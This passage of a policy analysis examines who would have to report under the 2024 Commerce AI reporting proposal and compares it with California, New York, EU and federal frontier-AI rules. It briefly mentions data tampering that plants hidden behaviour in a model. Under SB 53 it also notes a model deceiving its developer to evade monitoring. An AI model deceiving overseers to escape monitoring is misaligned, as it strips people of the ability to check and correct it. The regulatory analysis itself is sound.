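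Universities are even further from the threshold. A possible exception is Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which a company owned by the University of Chicago runs for the Energy Department. Argonne is planning a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200), which would be more than twice the threshold at 16-bit precision. The proposal does not specify whether the university's company, the laboratory or the department would have to report the machine, or whether one part of the government would have to notify another.

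### The falling price of a cluster at the threshold

A threshold fixed in operations per second gets cheaper to reach as chips improve. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a site almost exactly at the threshold, with 51,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.00 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Epoch estimates the site's capital cost at $1.6 billion.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that another Norwegian site will have 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, at a cost of $3.5 billion. At that rate, enough computing power to reach the threshold would cost about $670 million, 58% less than at the CoreWeave site.

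The real saving is probably smaller. Epoch's figures for both sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests Epoch estimates cost from electricity use. The Narvik site gets more than twice as much computing from each megawatt, so this method makes its computing look cheap even if Nvidia charges more for the newer chips.

A cluster's owner also pays for the servers that hold the chips and the network that connects the servers. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the servers and by 1.23 for the network, then takes off 15% for a bulk discount. The hardware therefore costs about 1.71 times the price of the chips.

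Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the computing speed a developer gets per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The cost of reaching a fixed threshold then falls by 23% a year and halves in a little over two and a half years. At that rate, a cost of $1.6 billion would take about 13 years to fall to $50 million. A move to lower precision could shorten that a great deal, since counting a chip's 4-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed immediately cuts the cost by half or more.

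BIS was counting on updates to the threshold to deal with this. To keep pace with the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured, Commerce would have had to raise it almost eightfold by December 2026. Only five owners in Epoch's data have a site large enough to meet that higher threshold. Google would be one of them only if BIS counted its linked sites as one cluster. But BIS did not commit to a schedule, and President Trump revoked the order requiring Commerce to make the updates.

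### Whether a small business could hold one

BIS put the general ceiling for a small business at $47 million in annual revenue or 1,500 employees, depending on the industry, with lower limits for some industries. A firm whose main business is renting out a cluster at the threshold will almost certainly have annual revenue above $47 million.

The firm with 24,000 B200s is 8% over the threshold at 8-bit precision. If it rents out each chip for $3 an hour and has customers for them 70% of the time, it earns 24,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours × 0.7, or about $440 million a year. That is more than nine times the revenue limit for a small firm. The price would have to fall to 32 cents an hour before the firm counted as small.

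One recent deal suggests that $3 is too low. According to press reports, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, or about $7.80 per chip per hour. Neither company has confirmed the figure, and the rent may cover more than the chips. At the same rate, the firm with 24,000 chips would earn about $1.6 billion a year.

The margin is smaller with new chips at low precision. A firm needs only about 2,480 of AMD's MI455X chips to reach the threshold if their 4-bit speed counts. Renting them out at $3 an hour each and 70% use would bring in about $46 million a year, just under the limit. But an MI455X is about ten times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so it should rent for much more than $3. A small chip-rental firm could therefore exceed the threshold in theory, but this is unlikely.

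Landlords are a more realistic case. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND* reports that Applied Digital has leased 400 megawatts of capacity in North Dakota to CoreWeave for roughly 15 years, for about $7 billion in total, or around $1.2 million per megawatt per year. A cluster at the threshold needs about 42 megawatts with the chips in Marble, so its landlord would collect about $49 million a year, slightly over the limit. With the efficiency Epoch projects for Narvik, the same computing power would need about 17 megawatts, and the landlord would collect only about $20 million a year.

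Applied Digital is much too big to be a small business under the federal rules, but a company that owned one such building could be one. If landlords had to report, BIS's certification would be hard to defend. These firms would also have the least to report, since they own neither the chips nor the models.

BIS also wrongly treated "well-resourced" firms as not small. The legal test for a small business is based on revenue or employees, regardless of how much money a firm has raised. A new AI laboratory with 80 staff, no product and $3 billion from investors could buy a cluster at the reporting threshold and still be a small business. Non-profits have no revenue limit and count as small if they are independent and not dominant in their field, so a rich research institute could qualify.

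Such a laboratory is legally a small entity, so a certification that left it out would be incomplete. But the laboratory could easily pay for a report, so it is weak evidence that thresholds catch start-ups that cannot afford to comply.

### Firms that cross the training threshold

The best-known argument that small firms would not have to report is based on what training requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whose lead authors work at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that training an advanced model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialized hardware. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training can therefore single out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, academics or individual researchers.

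The argument is stronger for clusters, because a start-up is more likely to cross the training threshold than the cluster threshold. A developer can rent chips for a few months without spending the $1.6 billion needed for its own cluster. At 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 35 million hours of H100 time. That costs $105 million at $3 an hour, or about $275 million at the price implied by the Colossus lease. Most start-ups could not pay either sum, but some have raised several times as much.

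Epoch forecast how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 operations. It first projected the compute used in each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed the threshold. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a new record, and counts versions that share one large training run as a single model.

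Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data above the threshold. Epoch's central forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios were 10 and 80 for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030, so the forecast was very uncertain even for the near future.

Recent hardware growth makes the forecast's low scenario less likely. That scenario assumed that investment would level off once companies had finished the clusters they were already building. But Epoch found in June 2026 that the largest data centre's computing power had been doubling every seven months, whereas Pilz and colleagues had measured a doubling time of nine months for the leading clusters up to early 2025. Bigger clusters do not necessarily mean more models above the threshold, however, because developers may use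 them to serve customers or to train a few much larger models.

The count of more than 200 models also overstates the number of firms that would have to report, because it is worldwide and the leading developers each release several models. If 15 American firms each trained ten such models, BIS would receive reports on 150 models from the number of companies it originally expected. Epoch recommended forecasting the number of developers as a next step.

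Epoch expects a training run of 10^26 operations, which was at the frontier in 2025, to be about average for a notable model in 2030. If computing speed per dollar keeps growing 1.3 times a year and rental prices follow, the training run that costs $105 million in 2026 will cost about $37 million by then, which many start-ups can raise. If Commerce left the threshold at 10^26, it would then apply to ordinary developers, and the price of training would no longer keep start-ups below it.

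### Proposals with much lower thresholds

Some campaigners want governments to know about far smaller clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/3,200 of the American threshold at 8-bit precision.

One server with eight B200s is over that limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents, and two Rubin chips would be enough at 8-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost between $384,000 and $768,000, based on Epoch's price range per chip, which includes a share of servers and networking. The limit would cover every holder in the table above, including the University of Illinois, and any start-up that owned a couple of servers.

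The threshold is low because of the treaty's purpose. BIS wanted to know who could train the largest models, while the institute wants to stop anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster out of small ones. A high threshold would allow that. The draft would also require clusters above the limit to be housed in monitored facilities, so a start-up would have to give up control of its machines as well as report them.

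The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has proposed a registry of chips. A registry can record each chip and its owner without anyone having to decide which machines form a cluster or which precision counts. It would include many more small firms than the 2024 proposal, but could require little work from each. Manufacturers already know how many chips they sold and to whom, so they could file most of the entries, and buyers would report only when they moved or resold chips.

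## What a firm would have to disclose to the Commerce Department

A firm over either threshold would first have notified BIS by email. BIS prescribed no format for the email, and the law firm Steptoe, in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), thought it could be fairly general. BIS would then have replied with detailed questions, and answering them would have been most of the work.

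### One reporting cycle

Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A start-up that planned to begin training a model on 1 August, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips, would have had nothing to report in January, because that notification covered plans only up to 15 July. It would have had to notify BIS in April, when the notification covered plans up to 15 October.

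The table follows the start-up through one cycle. The start-up's deadlines come from the proposal, but the dates of BIS's actions are invented because BIS set no deadlines for itself.

| Date | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The start-up notifies BIS of the planned run | fixed date |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions | no limit |
| 31 May | The start-up answers | 30 days |
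| 10 June | BIS tells the start-up that its answers are incomplete | no limit |
| 24 June | The start-up sends a corrected version | 14 days |
| 1 July | BIS asks for clarification | no limit |
| 8 July | The start-up replies | 7 days |
| 15 July | The next notification is due | fixed date |

In this example, the start-up has one week free before the next notification. BIS could keep sending back corrected versions that it found incomplete, allowing another 14 days each time. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, the technology trade group asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer the questions, and for fewer reports a year.

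Later reports might have taken less work, because BIS promised in its introduction to the rule in the Federal Register that a company with nothing new since its last report could simply say so. But the text of the rule doesn't include this promise. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), both asked, as SIIA had, whether a firm must report the same cluster again while it keeps running.

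The text can be read in two ways. If keeping a cluster counts as an applicable activity, the owner reports every quarter for as long as the cluster exists. If only acquiring it counts, the owner reports it, confirms for seven quarters that it has nothing further to report, and then stops, even though the cluster still exists. CCIA suggested that owners only confirm that a previously reported cluster is still operating, which is close to what BIS seems to have intended.

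A firm that drops below the thresholds or whose plans fall through also has to send the seven confirmations. If the start-up's investors pulled out in June, it would still have to email BIS on each of the next seven notification dates, the last 21 months after its only notification. Each email would take minutes, but a young company could easily forget one. Because the seven quarters have to be consecutive, a gap might restart the count.

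### Penalties and exemptions

BIS planned to add the rule to Part 702, the regulations it already uses for industrial surveys. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) pointed out that the penalties in Part 702 would therefore apply.

Under those regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces for firms it surveys, BIS can subpoena a firm that does not answer, and the government can then ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) when it created Part 702. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply can also be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

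A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The prison term matters more because it would apply to an individual. In a typical BIS survey, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the firm's knowledge, and at a start-up that official would probably be a founder. But the criminal penalty applies only to wilful failure, so an honest mistake should lead to a request for a correction.

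The penalty clause may also miss a firm that never notified BIS, because it applies to people who have received a survey or another request for information, and such a firm might never receive one. The Defense Production Act's own penalty for wilfully breaking rules made under this power probably covers that firm.

Part 702 offers small firms some relief that the industry groups did not mention in their comments. BIS may exempt a firm if it has been in business for less than a year or if answering would take it an unreasonable amount of time. BIS may also extend a deadline, usually by no more than two weeks. It decides case by case, and a firm must keep working towards the original deadline while it waits. These exemptions cover answers to BIS's questions, so a new start-up would probably still have had to send the notification.

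### What a developer would have had to describe

BIS listed four topics that its questions had to cover, and could add others. The Chamber of Commerce warned that answering would involve the teams that run a firm's computing infrastructure and build and test its models, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and lawyers. In a start-up, the same few people may do several of these jobs.

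**Training.** A developer would have had to describe its current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect training from tampering. The researchers have the plan for the run, and the infrastructure engineers have the chip reservations and logs of each training job. A start-up has these records too, because it couldn't manage weeks of training on thousands of chips without them.

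BIS would also want to know who can change the training data and code, and how the firm would notice a change, because someone who can alter the data could plant a hidden behaviour in the model. A firm without a security team may have no complete record of who changed what. If it rents its chips, it also depends on the cloud company for any account of guards, locks and entry logs. It may have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the cloud company, but under Part 702 such agreements do not excuse a firm from answering.

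BIS wanted to know about protection against "sophisticated threats" but did not define the term. Protecting a training run from ordinary criminals is much easier than protecting it from a foreign intelligence service, and a start-up would have to guess which standard BIS had in mind.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so BIS wanted to know who owned the weights, who possessed them and how the firm protected them. The owner and the holder are often different. For example, a start-up may own the weights while a cloud company stores them and a business partner keeps another copy to serve its own customers. A firm's lawyers can work out ownership from its contracts with employees, investors and partners, but it would need engineers to find all the copies.

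The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a portable drive. Their security therefore depends largely on which employees can copy the files and whether anyone would notice if they did. A security team would have a list of copies and a log of access to them. A start-up without such a team might discover while preparing its disclosure that every engineer can download the weights, and would then have to report this to the government in writing.

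Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, called for red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, developers had to report any results in four areas: helping people to make or use biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the same areas in its 2024 proposal and also asked what developers had done about the problems they found.

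A firm with a red team has test plans, transcripts, scores and reports on whether each fix worked. The biological tests need people who can recognize a dangerous answer, and a start-up is unlikely to employ any. It would have to hire outside experts or skip those tests.

The proposal would not have required a start-up to red-team its model. Steptoe noted that BIS could only collect information and could not make a firm adopt particular measures. A start-up that had never red-teamed its model could truthfully answer that it had no results. The firms that tested least would therefore have had the least to report, and BIS would have learned the least about their models. BIS would probably have followed up on an empty answer with more questions. Steptoe also advised firms to review their testing and security before any final rule, so a start-up might have run tests that the law did not require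 simply because BIS would ask about them.

BIS's January 2024 survey gives some idea of the detail the agency wanted. SIIA's comments indicate that the survey covered scores on general performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators, and pauses in development or deployment. SIIA wanted more room for explanation, partly because many protections belong partly in the model and partly in the application built around it. A start-up that supplies only the model may not know what protections its customers have added. It may also have no written policy on when it would pause.

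**Other information.** BIS could also ask about anything concerning a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This is the hardest topic to prepare for because firms can't assemble the records in advance. A large company can usually find an employee who knows the answer, but a start-up might have to find a consultant within 30 days.

BIS's ordinary industrial surveys also cover employment, finances, suppliers and customers, and the proposal did not rule these out. Part 702 requires BIS to stay within the purposes of the Defense Production Act and bars it from asking for information it can already get from another reliable source. But BIS can reject an answer that gives totals when it asked for details. If it asked a firm to describe each serious flaw, for example, it could reject an answer that said only that the firm had fixed nine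 out of ten.

In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy supported the rule and welcomed quarterly reports, but asked BIS to describe the required information more clearly. CCIA wanted BIS to write a standard questionnaire in consultation with industry and to collect only essential data. A published questionnaire would have helped start-ups most, because they could have kept the right records from the beginning of a training run.

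### What a cluster owner would have had to describe

A cluster owner that trains no models has far less to report. Biden's order required it to disclose only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. BIS repeated these three items in its introduction to the rule, and explained that owners would also have to report on training, weights and red-teaming if they developed dual-use foundation models.

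The cloud company with 50,000 B200s could answer in a short letter giving the data centre's address and the cluster's theoretical maximum of 2.25 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. It can get these facts from its lease, its inventory and Nvidia's data sheet, without needing a red team or a security team.

BIS left this distinction out of the text of the rule. The text requires BIS to send everyone who submits a notification questions on the same four topics, all of which concern models, and it never mentions a cluster's location. A cloud company could answer most of the questions by saying that it develops no models, but "other information" about national security risks might include who its customers are and what they run. If BIS had asked for that, the company would have had to write a much longer report instead of a letter, with help from its sales staff and perhaps its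 customers.

A start-up that rents out chips would therefore probably have had a light reporting burden, if it crossed the cluster threshold at all, while one that trained a very large model would have had a heavy burden.

### Who "owns" an open-source model

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that the questions about weights did not suit open-source models. It argued that who owns or possesses such a model is often unclear, because many people in different countries may work on it informally. It said these contributors are not equipped to track ownership and security, and that requiring them to do so might drive them away.

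Only someone who conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security about a model. A run that size costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly always a single organization paid for it and knows who owns the result. A volunteer who later improves the published model has to report only if their own training crosses the threshold, and someone who just downloads the model doesn't have to report because they do no training.

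A developer that has published its model's weights cannot list everyone who possesses them, because thousands of people may have copies. Security measures for the weights matter until release and are pointless afterwards. The sensible answer to the questions about possession and security is that the weights are public, and BIS could have said in the rule that it would accept this answer.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a model that several groups train together over the internet, each contributing some of the computing power. The total might exceed the threshold even if no single group's share does. The proposal does not specify who "conducts" such a run, and the groups might have no common owner to answer BIS's questions.

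Biden's order dealt with openly published weights separately. It required Commerce to consult the public on their benefits for innovation and their risks, including the removal of a model's safeguards, and then to advise the president. The proposed reporting rule had no special provision for such weights.

### Keeping the answers secret

From the combined answers, BIS would have learned where the most capable models were, how each company guarded them and which dangerous abilities its testers had found. A foreign intelligence service would badly want this information. A leak might be most dangerous for a start-up, since an honest description of weak security would show an attacker where to start.

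BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. Under Part 702, BIS treats every answer as confidential. Only the under secretary who heads BIS may release an answer, and only after deciding that keeping it secret would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully discloses an answer without that decision faces the same maximum penalty as a firm that wilfully refuses to answer.

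Industry groups were still worried about email. SIIA said people commonly email an encrypted file and then send the password in a second email, so anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. It wanted a secure government portal, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The proposal required email only for notifications and confirmations, and left BIS to specify how firms should send the detailed answers. The objection may therefore have been premature, but BIS could have prevented it by ruling out email for the answers.

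SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to state that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records, would not apply to the reports. Whether the reports would be exempt is not completely clear. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, an agency can withhold records if another law forbids their release. That law must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld.

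The Defense Production Act leaves BIS some discretion over disclosure but limits it with the national defence test, so the Act might qualify under Exemption 3 as a law that sets criteria for withholding information. The Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes*, an undated list of the secrecy laws that the department uses for this purpose, omits the relevant section but includes another section of the same Act, on foreign investment. The omission does not prove that a court would reject the section, and a separate FOIA exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably protect most answers anyway. The risk of disclosure through FOIA therefore seems small, and smaller than the risk of a break-in.

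In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, Protect Democracy asked BIS for the text of the Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI models, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. On 1 September the non-profit sued Commerce and three other federal bodies to enforce the request, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It did not ask for the companies' test results, but a similar request for names under the 2024 proposal could have harmed a start-up by revealing to competitors that it was planning a very large training run.

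### The case for asking more

Chaudhry (2024) thought BIS was asking for too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, he recommended several additions to the reports. The institute also proposed the chip registry.

The most demanding disclosure was the raw data from red-teaming, including odd results that testers usually discard. Companies tend to report averages, which can hide important results. Chaudhry imagined 100 biology experts testing whether a model helps them make a weapon. It improves their performance by 10% on average, but ten of them find a way to get a 20% improvement and another ten get none. The average would not show the ten who got the most help, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

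Raw data would let BIS find those ten, and a start-up might find it easier to hand over its logs than to summarize them carefully. But if a test succeeds, the logs may contain instructions for making a weapon, so collecting them from every developer would create a dangerous archive. BIS would also need its own biologists to read it. If a firm cannot share the raw data, Chaudhry suggested that it report the range and distribution of the results instead. This seems like the better rule because it would reveal the ten outliers without the instructions.

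He also wanted an anonymous profile of each tester, with their field, years of experience, earlier red-teaming work, professional certificates, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. A pass on a biological weapons test means little if the testers were software engineers, and BIS could not tell this from the score. Even a small firm could fill in the short form, though the profile would not be very anonymous in a start-up with one biologist. It would also often show that a small firm's testers were less qualified than a large company's, which might embarrass the firm but is information BIS would need.

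Another recommendation was that developers report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer that discovered one on 16 April could wait until its July notification to report it, and BIS might not get the details until August. A one-week deadline would be much better for an ability such as breaking into power stations. However, it can be difficult to decide what counts as unforeseen. Chaudhry counted an ability as unforeseen if nobody would reasonably expect it from the developer's planned activities. A company that writes down its predictions before training can apply that test, but a start-up that doesn't would have to choose between reporting every surprise and risking a breach.

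The first report would also have included a summary of the firm's past applicable activities and its existing safety and security measures, and the firm would have reported changes each quarter after that. This would have given BIS a baseline for judging later answers. A firm with written procedures could have mostly copied them. A start-up without any would have had to write them first, although it would have needed much of the same material to answer BIS's security questions.

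Chaudhry wanted developers to name the hardware they used for each training run, which would cost them almost nothing and let BIS check their figures against the cluster owners' reports. Suppose a developer reported a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but had occupied a cluster at the reporting threshold for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster could have performed nearly twice as many operations, and BIS could ask how the developer used the rest of the time.

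Finally, he proposed a confidential channel through which employees could tell BIS about risks their employer had left out or played down. BIS would do nearly all the work of running it. Hardware records could expose an understated training total, but an employee could also reveal dangerous test results missing from the company's report. The channel would probably work better in large companies, because in a firm of 30 people the founders could often guess who had complained.

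## What laws in force and pending bills ask of smaller developers

Since the 2024 Commerce proposal, American lawmakers have mostly stopped using clusters as the trigger for reporting. California and New York put duties on developers of large models, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that neither state's law covers companies that only supply computing power. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered them. It defined a large cluster with the same figure as Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second, and would have made operators check what their biggest customers were training. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

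The table shows how the newer measures with the clearest numerical triggers apply to the start-up that planned to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips. Suppose the start-up has revenue of $20 million a year and sells access to its model in the United States and Europe. At $3 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $126 million, so investors must have paid for most of it.

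| Measure | Who has duties | What the start-up owes | Largest fine it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A short public report and incident reports | None under the law itself |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same two tiers | Probably the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Probably none |
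| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers above 10^23 operations, with more duties above 10^25 | Full documentation, risk assessment, security and incident reports | €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (pending) | Developers above 10^26, with more duties for those above set levels of revenue and AI spending | A public report and incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |
| California, Keeping Human Control of AI Act (pending) | The largest developers | Nothing | Not covered |
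| Federal data-centre bill, H.R. 9183 (pending) | Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts | Nothing, because it rents its chips | Not covered |

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with any companies that control it or that it controls, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains such a model and is owned by a big technology company therefore counts as large, even if its own revenue is small.

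The independent start-up with $20 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases its model, it must publish a report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most of this would be on the product's web page anyway. The report does not have to cover the firm's security, its computing power or the results of its tests.

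Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks.

The start-up does have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. If a departing engineer takes a copy of the weights, or the start-up loses control of the model, it has to report this only if death or bodily injury results. It also has to report a model that deceives the company to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke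 it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

There is also a gap during training, because the start-up becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, but its model becomes a frontier model only once training has passed 10^26 operations. Weights stolen at 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as those of a frontier model.

The Act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. If the start-up published nothing, it would break the law but not risk this fine. The attorney general might instead try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, though so far he seems focused on much bigger companies. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53 and had sued OpenAI in November over how the company secured and monitored its model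 tests.

A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model is probably outside SB 53, even if the original developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and fine-tuning rarely needs anything close to 10^26 operations. The wording leaves some doubt, because the definition of a frontier model also counts the original training. But it would be strange to treat a firm that spent $50,000 on fine-tuning as the developer of a model that cost $100 million.

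### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

For the start-up, the most important difference is New York's deadline for reporting incidents, which CSIS gives as 72 hours. California allows 15 days, so after an incident that falls under both laws, the start-up would have to work to New York's deadline. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a small developer probably doesn't risk these fines.

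Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office also groups the three in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, which names them as the closely related state laws that the bill was meant to displace.

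A start-up that is ready to comply in California has probably done much of the work needed to comply in Illinois. It should still check the Illinois definitions, because a different revenue threshold, or a fine that also applied to small developers, would greatly change its position.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act is much more demanding for this start-up because its tiers depend on the model rather than the firm's revenue. The start-up can avoid the Act by not offering the model in Europe.

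The lower tier covers general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is a thousandth of the American one and about a third of the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That much computing costs about $105,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Almost any start-up that trains its own language model from scratch could cross the threshold.

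A developer in this tier has to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission also published in July 2025, includes a form for the documentation. A developer that signs the code fills in:

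- the model's name, release date, size, design and types of input and output
- how it distributes the model, under what licence, and for what uses
- how it trained the model and why it made the main design choices
- what data it used, where the data came from and how it selected them
- how much computation and energy the training took, and how it measured them

The form marks which entries are for the EU's AI Office, which are for national regulators and which are for companies that build on the model. The developer sends regulators their entries only on request, so many small firms may never have to send them, but they still have to keep the form accurate and up to date. A start-up can also see the questions before it begins training, which is what industry groups wanted from BIS.

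The upper tier begins at 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The start-up's model used 12 times that amount. The start-up therefore loses the open-source exemption and must red-team and otherwise test its model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing before a large run, they will often have to give notice before training begins, much as they would have under the 2024 Commerce proposal.

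The start-up could argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks. The Commission can reject that argument, which would be difficult to make for a general-purpose model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

CSIS notes that the Code of Practice, like California's law, sets reporting deadlines according to an incident's severity. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if no one has been injured. The developer might therefore have to report the departing engineer's copy to the EU but not to California.

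#### Firms that modify another company's model

The Commission's guidelines are clearer than SB 53 about firms that fine-tune other companies' models. Such a firm becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

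Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model. A modifier that doesn't know the original total can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. This substitute is much easier to exceed. A start-up that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model with systemic risk would be exempt if it knew the original had taken 1.2 × 10^26. If the large developer kept that figure secret, the start-up would become a provider and take on a provider's obligations.

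A firm that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its changes and the new data it used. A firm that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of the upper tier.

#### Relief and fines

Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The start-up may well qualify. If it does, the AI Act calls for simpler ways to comply, and for reporting under the code to reflect the firm's size and capacity. The start-up's documents may then need less detail, but all the main duties still apply.

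The Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the start-up, 3% is $600,000, so the maximum is €15 million, which is most of a year's revenue. As adopted in 2024, the Act uses the lower of the two amounts for small firms in its general article on penalties, but not in its article on general-purpose models. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up for late paperwork.

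### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a broad discussion draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with the state laws. They then introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four other sponsors, two from each party, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

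The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines three tiers of developer. A frontier developer is an entity that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

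Both amounts are totals for the previous 36 months. If the start-up has earned $20 million in each of the past three years, its $60 million total is over the revenue threshold for the large tier, and it stays out of that tier only because it has not reached the spending threshold. To reach $1 billion on training alone, it would need to pay for eight training runs like its first within three years, though the bill also counts spending on development, security and evaluation.

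By contrast, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product could spend $1 billion on training and stay in the lowest tier.

#### What the start-up would owe

The start-up would have to publish a report on its website when it released the model and again after any substantial modification. As in California, the report would give a contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The bill adds each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part in assessing the model.

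In California, only large developers have to report those assessments. The federal bill lists them for every frontier developer but requires only large developers to have a framework. The start-up could reasonably write that it has no framework and so no assessments to report, much as a firm without red-team results could write that it had none under the 2024 proposal.

The start-up could remove trade secrets and security details from the published version. It would have to describe the type of information it removed and explain why, keep that information for at least five years, and send the complete version to a new Commerce official, the under secretary for AI security. If security reasons required a confidential release, the start-up could postpone publication but would have to send the report to the under secretary by the time of the release.

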